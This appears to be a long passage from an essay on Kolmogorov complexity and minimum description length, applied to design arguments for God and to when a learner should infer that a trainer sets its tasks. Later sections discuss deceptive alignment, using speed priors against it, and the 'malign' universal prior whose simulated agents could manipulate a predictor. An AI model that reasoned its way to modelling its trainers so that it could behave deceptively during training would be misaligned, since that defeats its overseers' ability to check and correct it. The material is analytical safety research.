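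To see why, take the shortest program for d and follow it with the shortest program that turns d into x. Together they output x, so the shortest program for x cannot be longer than the two combined, apart from a fixed number of bits, c, for the instructions that join them. Rearranging gives

K(d) ≥ K(x) − K(x|d) − c

Suppose the shortest description of the world takes a million bits, and that someone who knew everything about the designer would need only another thousand bits to work out the world. The designer's description must then take at least 999,000 − c bits. This holds whether or not the designer has a brain, or any parts at all. If God's nature and intentions determine nearly every detail of the world, a full description of them contains nearly all the information in the world.

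This is weaker than it sounds, partly because K(x) may be small even if the world looks very complicated. In *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the universe to a cellular automaton, in which a few rules applied repeatedly produce intricate patterns. He says that if the laws of physics fit on one chalkboard, the universe is only as complex as those laws, regardless of the ships and cabbages they eventually produce. A designer of such a universe could also be simple. Quantum events may add an enormous number of random details, but the theist and the atheist can both leave those details to chance, which adds the same number of bits to both hypotheses.

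A part can even be more complex than the whole. *Some non-conventional ideas about algorithmic complexity* points out that a tiny program generates every finite string of bits, including one that encodes the collected works of the poet Leopardi. Picking out that one string takes a much longer description. We therefore cannot infer from the intricacy of an eye that the universe containing it, or its designer, takes many bits to describe. The physicist Don Page similarly suggests in *Religious and Scientific Faith in Simplicity* (2008) that the limited aspects of God we experience might be complex although God as a whole is simple.

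The inequality also holds for every other explanation. If d stands for the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, and these determine nearly everything that happens, then they too must contain nearly all the information in the world, yet nobody takes this as an objection to physics. To show that a designer is a worse explanation, Dawkins needs K(d) + K(x|d) to be much larger than K(x), but the inequality gives only a lower bound on this sum.

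The sum comes close to that minimum when the shortest program for x computes d along the way. Suppose x describes everything on Earth, including hammers. The shortest program for x probably simulates physical processes that lead to people, who then make the hammers. These people are far more complicated than a hammer, but they add nothing to the length of the program, because it already computes them as part of the simulation. A program that left them out would be longer, since it would need separate instructions for the shapes of the hammers.

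Theists hold that nothing in the world produces God, so a program that simulates only the physical world would not compute God in this way. God would add nothing to the length only if the shortest program for the world started from God. Page replies to Dawkins that it is not obvious that God would add any complexity to the world. The inequality cannot settle this because it compares the designer with the world, and settling it would require comparing the world with a designer to the world without one.

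### What Swinburne's God costs

Measured in bits, Swinburne's claim that unlimited power is simpler than limited power holds up better than some of his arguments for it. An arbitrary 30-digit number takes about 100 bits to state, because each decimal digit takes about 3.3. A description of a god who can move at most some 30-digit number of kilograms has to include that number. A description of a god without a limit can leave the number out, or use a few bits to say that there is no limit. A hundred bits reduce the prior probability by a factor of about 10³⁰.

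But a round number such as 10³⁰ also takes few bits to describe, since we can write it as a short formula. The same is true of a googolplex, 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, which takes fewer bits than most 30-digit numbers although it is far larger. Description length therefore counts against arbitrary limits, whatever their size, but gives little support to Swinburne's view that infinity is much simpler than a googolplex.

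We can also use bits to assess Wynn's objection that *some* limited god might be more probable than an unlimited one because there are so many ways to be limited. Suppose it takes 20 bits to say that there is a limit with 30 digits, and another 100 to say which limit it is. Each of these limited gods then has a prior 2¹²⁰ times smaller than the unlimited god's. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so together they are only about 2²⁰, or a million, times less probable. Miller is right that having many possible exceptions does not make an exception likely. But the unlimited god's advantage over all the limited ones together is about 20 bits, not the 120 it has over each one, and it comes entirely from the bits needed to say that there is a limit.

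The longer part of the description is what the agent wants and how those wants lead to the world we see. The program has to include this to get from the agent to the data, because an agent that can do anything might produce any world or none, so its power alone predicts almost nothing. Swinburne answers that God does whatever is best. "Best" is one word in English, but Yudkowsky warns that such words are labels for ideas the listener already has. We could replace the whole sentence about the witch with the made-up word "Fnord", and it would be no simpler, since we would first have to tell the listener what "Fnord" means. Alexander likewise says that we need definitions of "good" and "powerful" to single out one God from all the possible deities.

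Swinburne has a partial answer, because he derives God's goodness from omnipotence and necessary moral truths. A short program can have a very long output, as a program that generates the digits of pi does. If some short rule generated all the moral truths, however slowly, a program describing a God who acted on them could include that rule instead of the truths themselves. But nobody has written such a rule. If moral truths are many unrelated verdicts, a program that computes what God will do must include each verdict that affects the world.

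Leibniz proposed a purpose that might be shorter to state. As Chaitin reports in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Leibniz thought that God makes the world as rich and varied as possible while keeping the ideas that determine it as simple as possible. A God with this aim would be likely to choose a few elegant laws with intricate results, which is roughly what physicists find. Leibniz also noticed that every finite set of points fits some equation, but that the equation will be extremely complex if the points are random. So a law that fits the data is evidence of such a God only if it is much shorter than the data.

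However, an atheist can keep Leibniz's rule without God, because a program that contains the rule can apply it directly. Adding a person who carries out the rule makes the program longer, and the extra length is justified only if the person helps predict something else, perhaps religious experiences or miracles.

### Is a mind short to describe?

Yudkowsky argues that minds seem simple to us only because we don't see the machinery behind our own emotions. His example is Norse villagers, who could explain lightning by saying that a powerful being was angry. It takes much longer to teach someone Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, than to tell them about the thunder god Thor, because we are born understanding anger but have to learn calculus. But a computer program that simulates Maxwell's equations is fairly short, and a program for Thor would be longer because it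 would have to simulate an intelligent, emotional mind.

The Thor hypothesis also leaves most of the data unexplained. Lightning obeys Maxwell's equations in detail, so a program that contained Thor would still need the equations, perhaps as part of the description of his behavior.

The comparison is fairest when Thor is a basic part of the theory. Norse villagers knew many angry people, so they already needed a theory that included minds. Adding one more mind might have taken few extra bits, and most of the extra bits would have described Thor's power over the weather.

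Yudkowsky's example is a humanlike mind, to which evolution gave particular fears, appetites and loyalties. Intelligence by itself may be much simpler. A program that plays perfect chess would fit on a few pages. It would follow every possible game to its end and choose a move that leads to the best result it can force, although no computer could finish running it.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, extends this idea from chess to every environment that a program could simulate. At each step, it considers every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past actions, and weights each program by the universal prior. It uses these weighted programs to calculate the expected total reward of each possible course of action, then takes the first action of the course with the highest total. Hutter writes in his guide that combining the universal prior with decision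 theory gives an optimal agent for any unknown environment.

Mathematicians can write AIXI's definition in a line or two, so great intelligence does not always need a long description. But no computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the universal prior exactly. Limiting the length and running time of the programs AIXI considers would make it computable and keep its description fairly short, but it would still be far too slow to run in practice.

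Whether this counts as a simple mind depends on whether running time is counted. Kolmogorov complexity leaves it out, but Levin complexity, which Hutter also describes, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A mind that had to try every program of 1,000 bits would take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which would add at least 1,000 bits to its score. Dawkins could say that a mind with a short program is still complex, because its complexity is in the running time. A theist could reply that God is not a computer and needs no time to reach an answer.

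AIXI also has no purposes of its own, since its rewards come from outside. To turn it into the designer of a universe, we would have to specify rewards that led it to make this universe rather than another. AIXI therefore removes one reason to think that a designer needs a long description, but stating what the designer wants still adds to the description's length.

### Which machine?

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much they can differ between machines. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with the programming languages Lisp and Python. A Lisp interpreter written in Python is a Python program that runs any Lisp program. Putting the interpreter in front of a Lisp program makes a Python program with the same output. So the Python complexity of any string exceeds its Lisp complexity by at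 most the length of the interpreter. The same is true in the other direction, using a Python interpreter written in Lisp.

That limit is reassuring if we fix two machines first and then study longer and longer strings, because the interpreter's length eventually becomes negligible compared with the data. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference between its two complexities can be "literally anything", as Sterkenburg (2026) observes in *Solomonoff Induction*. The dispute about God is of the second kind, because both hypotheses are already fixed. We could build a machine with a single instruction that stands for Swinburne's God, which would give theism a very short description, or one that does the same for Maxwell's equations.

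When Swinburne treats power, belief and choice as simple because they are familiar, he is in effect choosing a machine with a description of people already built in. One commenter on *Occam's Razor* defends this sort of choice, arguing that Solomonoff's theory doesn't tell us which language to use and that the lengths of English descriptions contain a useful bias for our environment. On this view, the thunder god was a reasonable idea that failed when people investigated it. That seems fair to the Norse villagers, since people and animals caused many of the things they noticed. But the argument gives us less reason to trust English about the origin of the universe, because English developed among people who mostly talked about one another.

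Physics might supply a natural machine for measuring description length. Page reports the physicist David Deutsch's view that the laws of physics determine what is simple. But Deutsch also notes that God could have made himself appear to have any degree of complexity, so Page finds it a bit dubious to say that God's complexity determines God's probability.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that the choice of machine also affects ordinary predictions. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" machine with different basic operations, the second program is shorter, so a learner using that machine may expect a one after seeing ten zeros. The same problem arises with the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", meaning green until some future time and blue afterwards.

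Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Each machine's version of the prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other version gives it. A theorem in Bayesian statistics then implies that the versions' predictions will almost surely converge.

Even if this reply works for predictions, it doesn't help us decide between two hypotheses that predict the same data. Suppose one program computes the laws of physics, and another computes a God who always acts according to those laws. No observation will change the odds between them, so the odds will always equal the ratio of their priors, which depends on the machine.

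### The prior nobody can calculate

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for x, we would have to run all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and there is no general method for telling which. We may keep finding shorter programs for x, but in general we cannot tell when we have reached the shortest.

A theist could show that God is simple by producing a short program that describes God, if a program can do that, whereas Dawkins has to show that no such program exists. Failing to find one is some evidence for his view, but people who did not know where the digits of pi came from would also have failed to find a short program for them.

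In practice, a learner has to approximate the universal prior, for example by searching for programs for a limited time. Neth argues that this undermines the reply about convergence, using a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prior that a program can calculate, Putnam constructs a sequence that always goes against the prior's predictions. If the prior gives the next bit at least an even chance of being 1, the bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Because a program can calculate the prior, a program can also produce this sequence. But the prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

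So every computable prior rules out some computable pattern, and two approximations may rule out different ones, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that two such priors can, with positive probability, move towards complete disagreement as we update them on the same evidence. Defenders of the universal prior therefore have to choose between exact versions that converge but that nobody can use, and usable approximations that may never converge.

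One could answer that the exact prior represents what we really believe, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have beliefs no program could calculate. If he is right, Dawkins and Swinburne could each adopt a reasonable approximation, look at the same evidence and still disagree about what to expect next.

Sterkenburg raises a more basic doubt about whether the universal prior supports simplicity at all. The prior's main merit is that it eventually learns any computable pattern. It does so because it gives some weight to every such pattern, and the extra weight on shorter descriptions plays no clear part. He points out that one can define the same family of priors with random sources other than a fair coin, and the connection with short descriptions then disappears. The prior's success as a predictor is therefore no reason to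 think that short hypotheses are more likely to be true. Swinburne needs such a reason, and so does Dawkins if he calls God improbable because God would take many bits to describe.

### A God beyond computation

The universal prior covers only what a program can produce, which may exclude God. A God who knew every truth of arithmetic would know whether each program ever stops. No program can work that out in every case, so no program, however long, could produce everything God knows. No program can compute AIXI either, so when we call AIXI simple we are measuring the length of a mathematical definition, not of a program.

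Page suggests that if God exists necessarily, God has no complexity, because specifying God would require no information. But we still need bits to say which necessary thing we mean. The value of the millionth digit of pi is necessary, yet a program that calculates it has to contain the number one million and a method for calculating pi.

We could ignore God's inner nature and score only God's effects on our data. Some program can output any finite record of observations, since it can store the record. But the universal prior would then represent God by whatever computable process produces the same observations. If a godless process also produces them, we couldn't use the prior to distinguish the two.

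Another option is to use a more powerful machine, with an "oracle" that supplies the answers to a problem no program can solve, such as which programs stop. Such a machine could describe some uncomputable minds. But Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's argument applies again to predictors that use the oracle, and to those that use each stronger oracle in the standard hierarchy. None of those oracles supplies every truth of arithmetic. On a machine with all of these oracles built in, much of God's knowledge would take only a few bits to describe. But an atheist would have no reason to accept that measurement, because the machine would already contain much of the knowledge whose description length was in dispute.

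## What a trainer hypothesis costs a learner and when it pays

Nobody can calculate the universal prior, but a learner that has thought of a few hypotheses can still compare them. It can write each one in a fixed language, use it to describe the data, and count the bits. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. In the simplest version, two-part coding, a hypothesis H has this total cost for data D:

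total cost = L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis. The learner prefers the hypothesis with the lowest total.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state, but we then have to list large errors. As Leibniz noticed, some equation always fits every point, but it usually takes many bits to state and predicts new points badly. The curve that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the curve and its errors, is normally somewhere in between.

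A small saving on each item can justify a long hypothesis if there are enough items. Grünwald also describes a string of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. If we give 0 a probability of 0.8, each symbol takes about 0.72 bits to encode on average instead of 1. Over the whole string we save about 2,800 bits, far more than we need to state the number 0.8.

### A trainer for 500 bits or for 40

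In a made-up example, a learner records whether each task is harder or easier than the one before, and 89 per cent are harder. If the learner treats the two outcomes as equally probable, it needs one bit per task. If it uses a hypothesis that gives "harder" a probability of 0.89, it needs half a bit per task on average.

Suppose the learner knows only about puzzles, and adding a trainer who likes to raise the difficulty takes 500 bits. If the trainer hypothesis saves an average of 0.5 bits per task, it breaks even after 1,000 tasks. After 1,200 tasks it has saved 600 bits, so its total is 100 bits shorter than that of the model with no pattern, and the odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in its favour. Luck would typically shift the saving by about 30 bits either way. Five hundred bits is about 60 characters of plain text, far too few to describe a person from scratch, but a longer description only delays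 the break-even point. A description of a million bits would break even after two million tasks.

Now suppose the learner's world model already contains people who set exercises. The learner only has to add that one of them sets these tasks, which we will assume takes 40 bits. (For comparison, picking out one person among eight billion takes 33.) The trainer hypothesis now takes 80 tasks to save as many bits as it adds.

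Both learners posit the same person, and a full description of that person is equally long for both. The second learner needs fewer extra bits because its model already includes people, who help it predict other things. Its decision depends on how many bits the trainer hypothesis adds to that model. Someone who objects that a trainer is far more complicated than a puzzle is counting the full description, including the bits the model already contains.

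The learner could also use a direct model, which predicts the data without mentioning a trainer. Suppose the rule "tasks usually get harder" takes 60 bits to state and saves the same 0.5 bits per task. The table shows how many bits each hypothesis saves relative to the model with no pattern, after subtracting the bits needed to state it.

| Hypothesis | Extra cost | After 100 tasks | After 1,000 tasks | After 1,200 tasks |
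|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer, if the learner knows only puzzles | 500 | −450 | 0 | 100 |
| Trainer, if the learner already knows of people | 40 | 10 | 460 | 560 |
| Direct model | 60 | −10 | 440 | 540 |

The direct model beats the 500-bit trainer by 440 bits but loses to the 40-bit trainer by 20 bits, which puts the odds at about a million to one in favor of the 40-bit trainer. More tasks don't change either gap, because the rule and the trainer save the same number of bits on each task.

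A person could take fewer bits to describe than a four-word rule. The rule has to define difficulty and specify how often it rises, whereas a learner that knows about people who set exercises may already know that they start with easy ones. But a direct model could use the same knowledge. "These tasks come in the order that exercises usually do" doesn't mention anyone who sets them, and it might also take only 40 bits. The learner would then have no reason to prefer the trainer hypothesis unless it helped predict something else.

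### One purpose or nine rules

Philo asked Cleanthes why he did not stop at the material world. A learner can likewise ask why it should not stop at the pattern. It should posit a trainer only if the trainer's purpose helps it predict something it could not predict from the pattern alone, or lets it predict the same things in fewer bits.

A purpose may make the trainer hypothesis shorter than a list of separate rules when there are several patterns. Suppose there are nine, such as tasks getting harder, topics rotating, no task appearing twice, and an easier version following each failure. Nine separate rules at 60 bits each take 540 bits. If a single trainer leads the learner to expect all nine patterns, even the learner that knows only puzzles should prefer the trainer, which takes it 500 bits to describe. With eight patterns, the rules would take 480 bits, and that learner should prefer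 them.

In *The New AI*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003) gives a similar explanation for why we believe in universal gravitation. Nobody has checked that apples fall on planets in other galaxies, but we expect them to because a theory with separate laws for apples on other planets would be more complicated.

However, the trainer hypothesis keeps its lead only if it predicts the nine patterns about as precisely as the rules do. "Someone wants me to improve" is only a vague reason to expect topics to rotate, whereas a rule can give their exact order. If the trainer hypothesis saves 0.01 bits less per task than the rules on each pattern, it loses 0.09 bits per task, and its lead of 40 bits disappears after about 450 tasks. The learner could make the hypothesis more precise by adding that this trainer likes topics to rotate in a certain order, but such preferences take bits too. If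 the learner has to add nine of them, it ends up with nine rules plus a trainer. Philo had the same complaint about an ideal world that matches the material one item by item.

A single rule may also explain all nine patterns. A computer program that always picks a task the learner has an even chance of solving would raise the difficulty as the learner improved and lower it after failures. The learner could describe that program without mentioning whoever wrote it. A direct model leaves out the trainer because mentioning one does not help with prediction, so a trainer may still exist.

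### Where the regress stops

Once a learner accepts a trainer hypothesis, it can ask who trained the trainer. Each further trainer is worth adding only if it makes the total description shorter.

Suppose the trainer works for a school, and adding the school to the hypothesis takes 30 bits. The school changes the syllabus every term, and knowing this saves 0.05 bits per task, so the school is worth including after 600 tasks. A ministry oversees the school, and adding it would take another 30 bits. But the ministry affects the tasks only through the syllabus, which the learner already predicts as well as it can. Including the ministry would save no bits on the tasks, so the learner leaves it out no matter how many tasks arrive.

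The regress stops at the school, although the ministry exists and has causes of its own. The learner has not found an ultimate explanation and does not need one. Where it stops depends on the data, so a letter from the ministry among the tasks could give it a reason to go one level further. Cleanthes said only that he had found a deity and would stop there, whereas counting bits gives the learner a reason to stop at one level rather than the level before or after.

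An endless series of designers can be described in a few bits, just as a short program can print digits forever. The sentence "Every designer has a designer" is enough. But it doesn't help predict the tasks, so adding it makes a hypothesis longer without any benefit.

A designer of the universe is harder to defend by counting only the complexity it adds to an existing theory. If we enlarge our model of a person to describe God, as Swinburne proposes, God might add little complexity to a theory that already contains people. But God is also supposed to explain why there are people, so a theory that begins with God has to include its own definition of a person. A theist could reply that the same definition would then help to describe human minds. But if the laws of physics are enough to produce human minds, the definition doesn't make the theory any simpler.

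### Purposes and mechanisms

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, show how to calculate whether a goal or a mechanism better predicts a system's behaviour. They build on Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They describe a system either as a device that turns inputs into outputs by a rule or as an agent that pursues a goal. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour.

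They discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't tell us why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, for which they use the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

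The description of AlphaGo is short only for someone who knows the rules of Go and can work out good moves. Orseau and colleagues similarly leave part of the agent's description out of the count in their experiments, in which a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, which gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each. There are 4²⁴ such devices, so specifying one takes 48 bits. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the four balloons, and specifying which takes two bits. But predicting the agent also requires a map of the grid and a method for finding the best route, and the two bits include neither. The comparison is fair if the observer already has both, just as 40 bits is a fair count for a trainer if the learner already knows about people. Orseau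 and colleagues report that some of the triangle's paths still fit a device better, even though this way of counting favours agents.

Their method also allows an agent to change its goal. It gives a change at step t a probability of 1/(t + 1), so encoding a change after a thousand steps takes about ten bits, plus the bits needed to name the new goal. A learner could therefore keep believing in a trainer whose aims changed occasionally, but if they changed with every task, the trainer hypothesis would add more bits than it saved.

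Even if a purpose saves bits, there may be no one who has it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that we can generally interpret a given system as an agent in many ways. It questions whether we can tell agents from non-agents in principle. On this view, the learner has found that it helps to treat the source of its tasks as a trainer, but not that it has one. Like the explorers in Plantinga's example, the learner can get further evidence by looking for other effects. A real trainer might answer a question or appear in records unrelated to the tasks.

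A short description also does not reveal what the trainer wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. If one pair fits the behaviour, the pair with both parts reversed also fits and is about equally simple. A trainer who wants the learner to improve and always chooses the best tasks for that aim would set the same tasks as one who wants it to stay ignorant and always chooses the worst tasks for that aim. The paper also argues that any reasonable account of human wants takes more bits to describe than some absurd accounts that fit the same behaviour. A learner that always took the shortest account could therefore be right that it has a trainer but wrong about what the trainer wants.

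### Data that make a trainer cheaper or dearer

Human text reduces the extra description length of a trainer hypothesis more than anything else in this list. Grünwald points out that we can compress English text by first describing English grammar, because most sequences of words are not grammatical. By the same reasoning, a learner with enough text should describe people, since what someone writes next depends on what they know and want. Over billions of words, even a very long description of people can save more bits than it takes up. Text also describes teachers, examinations and the training of computer systems, so the learner may have little to add except that it is in such a situation itself.

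Traces of human choice can be evidence even in data about physics. Grünwald gives the example of a table of the heights from which somebody dropped an object and the times it took to reach the ground. Newton's law shortens the description of the times but not of the heights, because it doesn't determine which heights the experimenter chose. A height of up to ten metres, given to the nearest millimetre, takes about 13 bits to state. If every height is a whole number of metres, each takes only about three, so noticing this saves about ten bits per row.

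The learner could get all of that saving from the rule "heights are whole metres", so this trace alone does not justify positing an experimenter. The learner would have a better reason to posit one if doing so also led it to expect three drops from each height, a gap at lunchtime and a repeat of any drop with an implausible time.

Changes of task after errors are better evidence of a trainer than rising difficulty, because a counter could raise the difficulty at every step without using the learner's answers. If tasks are drawn at random from 16 topics, stating each topic takes four bits. If instead half of the tasks that follow an error are on the topic the learner got wrong, a learner that knows this saves about one bit per error. It can infer that something registers its answers, but that could be much like a thermostat, for which "if the answer is wrong, repeat the topic" and "get the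 learner to master every topic" are about equally good descriptions. The purpose becomes the better description when the responses are varied and all serve the same end, for example when the source also tries a different kind of explanation or returns to an earlier skill that the learner lacks.

A trainer hypothesis adds more complexity to a learner's model when the data are narrow and physical. A learner that sees only readings from an automatic weather station has no use for people in its model, so it would have to add everything needed to describe a trainer, and doing so would simplify little else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses training a system on limited data for one task as a way of restricting its capabilities. This could also hide the trainer if the data contained no people, though the paper does not suggest it for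 that purpose. One of the paper's examples of a narrow system, however, is a self-driving car, whose data are full of pedestrians and other drivers.

A trainer who shuffles the tasks removes whatever the learner could have inferred from their order. The trainer hypothesis then predicts the order no better than chance, so its 40-bit disadvantage remains even after a million tasks. In general, data that a purpose does not help to predict are not evidence for or against a trainer, since both hypotheses give them the same probability. The content of shuffled tasks may still reveal the trainer, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggest about abstract puzzles.

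### Learners that do not write their hypotheses down

The example assumed description lengths of 500 and 40 bits, but these depend on the code, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine. According to Grünwald, early work on minimum description length tried to choose the code that did best in the worst case, but this was not always practical.

In a neural network, the hypothesis is a setting of the weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the prior we choose over the weights determines their description length, and so which kinds of solution a two-part code favours. The paper proves a counterpart of the invariance theorem for universal two-part codes, but the constant in it could easily exceed the 20 bits that separate the trainer from the direct model.

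*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, prequential coding, which conveys a trained network without transmitting its weights. The sender trains a network on the labels sent so far and uses it to encode the next ones. The receiver knows the training procedure and can train an identical network, so by the end the receiver has both the labels and the trained network. The regret is the number of extra bits this takes compared with encoding the same labels using the fully trained network.

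This method measures how many bits a trainer hypothesis takes to learn by adding up what the learner loses through poor predictions before it notices the pattern. At half a bit per task, a learner that takes 80 tasks to notice loses 40 bits. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of what the network has learned. In their tests on two standard image collections, regret also closely tracked how much worse networks did on new images. But regret is a single figure for everything a network has learned, so we could not tell from it how many of the bits concerned a trainer.

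### The time it takes to compute a trainer

Two-part coding ignores running time, and simulating a person could take a very long time. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Schmidhuber proposed a prior that accounts for running time. He assumes that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute is at most proportional to 1/t. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he defends this assumption by observing that a computer produces most of its data within microseconds, while a few files take hours and very few take days.

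Schmidhuber arrived at the speed prior by imagining a designer. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a "Great Programmer" with large but limited resources runs all possible universes by the fastest method. An observer in one of them could infer that the Programmer had enough resources to compute that observer. The observer could not tell whether the Programmer was interested in it or even aware of it, since it might be a by-product of a search for something else. A learner could likewise have good evidence that a computer produces its tasks without any evidence that anybody is watching.

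Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version of the speed prior with a simple formula:

weight of p = 2^(−length of p) / running time of p

As in Levin complexity, each doubling of a program's running time counts as one extra bit of length. In the invented example, the 40-bit trainer was 20 bits ahead of the direct model. If the program that simulates the trainer takes a million times as long to run as the direct model, that lead disappears, because a million is about 2²⁰. If it takes a billion times as long, the direct model is ahead by about ten bits, even though its description is longer.

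Filan and colleagues also show that Schmidhuber's original version is roughly equivalent to counting every bit of length twice. The trainer hypothesis would then start 40 bits ahead and could run about a trillion times slower before losing that lead. So speed priors differ considerably in how heavily they penalise a short, slow hypothesis.

The penalty is also small compared with what a learner can save over many tasks. In the version with the simple formula, a simulation that runs 10¹⁵ times as slowly as the direct model adds a penalty of about 50 bits, leaving the trainer hypothesis 30 bits behind. If its predictions also saved 0.1 bits per task, they would make up the difference after 300 tasks. The penalty keeps growing only if the simulation gets slower relative to the direct model, perhaps because the simulated trainer rereads the whole record before choosing each task. Filan and colleagues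 prove that programs whose running time grows faster than that of a rival with the same output eventually contribute almost nothing.

A fair comparison must also penalize the trainer hypothesis for the trainer's planning. Orseau and colleagues found that almost everything may look like an agent if the comparison penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning. To compensate, they suggest counting each bit in the description of an agent's goal as two bits.

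A learner need not simulate a trainer in detail, just as we can expect a teacher to set harder exercises next week without simulating her neurons. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in chemistry, where researchers use approximations because nobody can calculate the behaviour of large molecules directly from quantum physics. They point out that a system with limited computing power will underestimate how well a theory fits the data if it cannot work out what the theory predicts. A detailed theory of the trainer could therefore lose to a rival theory even if it was short and true. A rough summary, such as "sets harder tasks and repeats topics after errors", would be quick to use but hard to distinguish from a list of direct rules.

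The proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain data without pursuing goals, uses both length and computing time to argue that the system is unlikely to adopt theories with hidden agendas. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less probable in advance. The agenda would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions, which would lower the theory's likelihood. This is a good argument against including an agent that doesn't improve predictions, but not against including a trainer who affects the data. If including the trainer improves predictions by half a bit per task, the learner recovers the ten bits in 20 tasks.

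Schmidhuber treats the speed prior as a belief about the world and infers that radioactive beta decay only looks random and that large-scale quantum computers will not work well. A learner can reject these conclusions and still limit its own computing time, since that limit need not apply to the world.

Some people who work on AI safety have considered using a time penalty to stop a system from reasoning about its trainers' goals. They are concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system has its own goal but behaves as its trainers intend during training. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) sets out the idea that such a system has to model the intended goal as well as its own while it performs its tasks, so a strict enough time penalty might eliminate the extra modelling. It also gives a rebuttal. When tasks are varied and models are large, training may favour systems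 that learn quickly by finding the simplest solution to each problem, and simplicity would then still determine what they learn. If knowing the trainers' goal helps the system predict its rewards, the time penalty would keep that knowledge out only until the improvement in prediction outweighed the penalty for the extra computation.

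## Whether the universal prior favours hypotheses that contain agents

The learner in the invented example had to think of a trainer before it could compare the trainer hypothesis with others. The universal prior has no such limit, because it gives some weight to every program that outputs the data. Some of these programs simulate universes. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings would evolve in some of those universes and might deliberately produce the data that somebody elsewhere is trying to predict. If he is right, part of the prior's weight is on designer hypotheses that nobody has proposed.

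### How the data could have authors

Christiano imagines a camera and a system that uses the universal prior to predict what the camera will record. One program that outputs this record simulates our universe and reports what reaches the camera. This program is fairly long because it has to specify where the camera is. If there are 10²⁴ planets, picking out one takes about 80 bits. The program must then locate the camera on that planet and specify how light becomes a string of 0s and 1s.

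Christiano thinks that a very different sort of program could compete with this one. His argument has four steps:

1. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. It can do so for any length of time, since the universal prior ignores running time.
2. Intelligent agents evolve in some of these universes and gradually come to control much of what happens there.
3. To output a string, the program needs a rule for reading one from the universe, such as "report the state of this cell every thousand steps". Agents who understood their own physics could work out which rules of this kind are short.
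4. Some of these agents might want to affect decisions in other universes. They would then have a reason to make the cells that short rules report spell out the data that a predictor somewhere else receives.

A program that simulates such a universe and reports the right cell will output the camera's record, so it counts as a hypothesis about the camera. On this hypothesis, agents in the simulated universe chose every bit of the record, though they did not build the camera or the planet it stands on. People who discuss the argument often call the prior "malign", because the agents could stop copying the record once somebody relied on it. How serious that is depends on how much weight the prior gives these programs.

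In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu invents a programming language to show that the shortest program for a task can be an indirect one. The language works like Python, except that it deletes every letter and digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write a long program is therefore to type out the one command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and put the rest in quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person types next might simulate the person's surroundings, the Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. A program that simulates more can be shorter, because the universe probably had a simpler beginning than the Earth.

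### Counting the bits

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented the rule in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language, and he uses the smallest figure. He adds eight bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, enough to specify an 8-by-8 square, and two bytes to say which cell to report and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

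The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu mentions a pattern of 10 cells that grows forever and another of 12 cells that copies itself in a variant of the game. Neither resembles an intelligent being, and nobody has found an 8-by-8 pattern that leads to one. Using the smallest figure for the rule also means choosing a machine that suits the hypothesis. Xu defends this by arguing that agents would concentrate on predictors whose machines happened to make the agents' own universe short to describe. But if we fix the predictor's machine first, the agents with the most weight will live in whichever inhabited universe is shortest to describe on that machine, which might not be the Game of Life.

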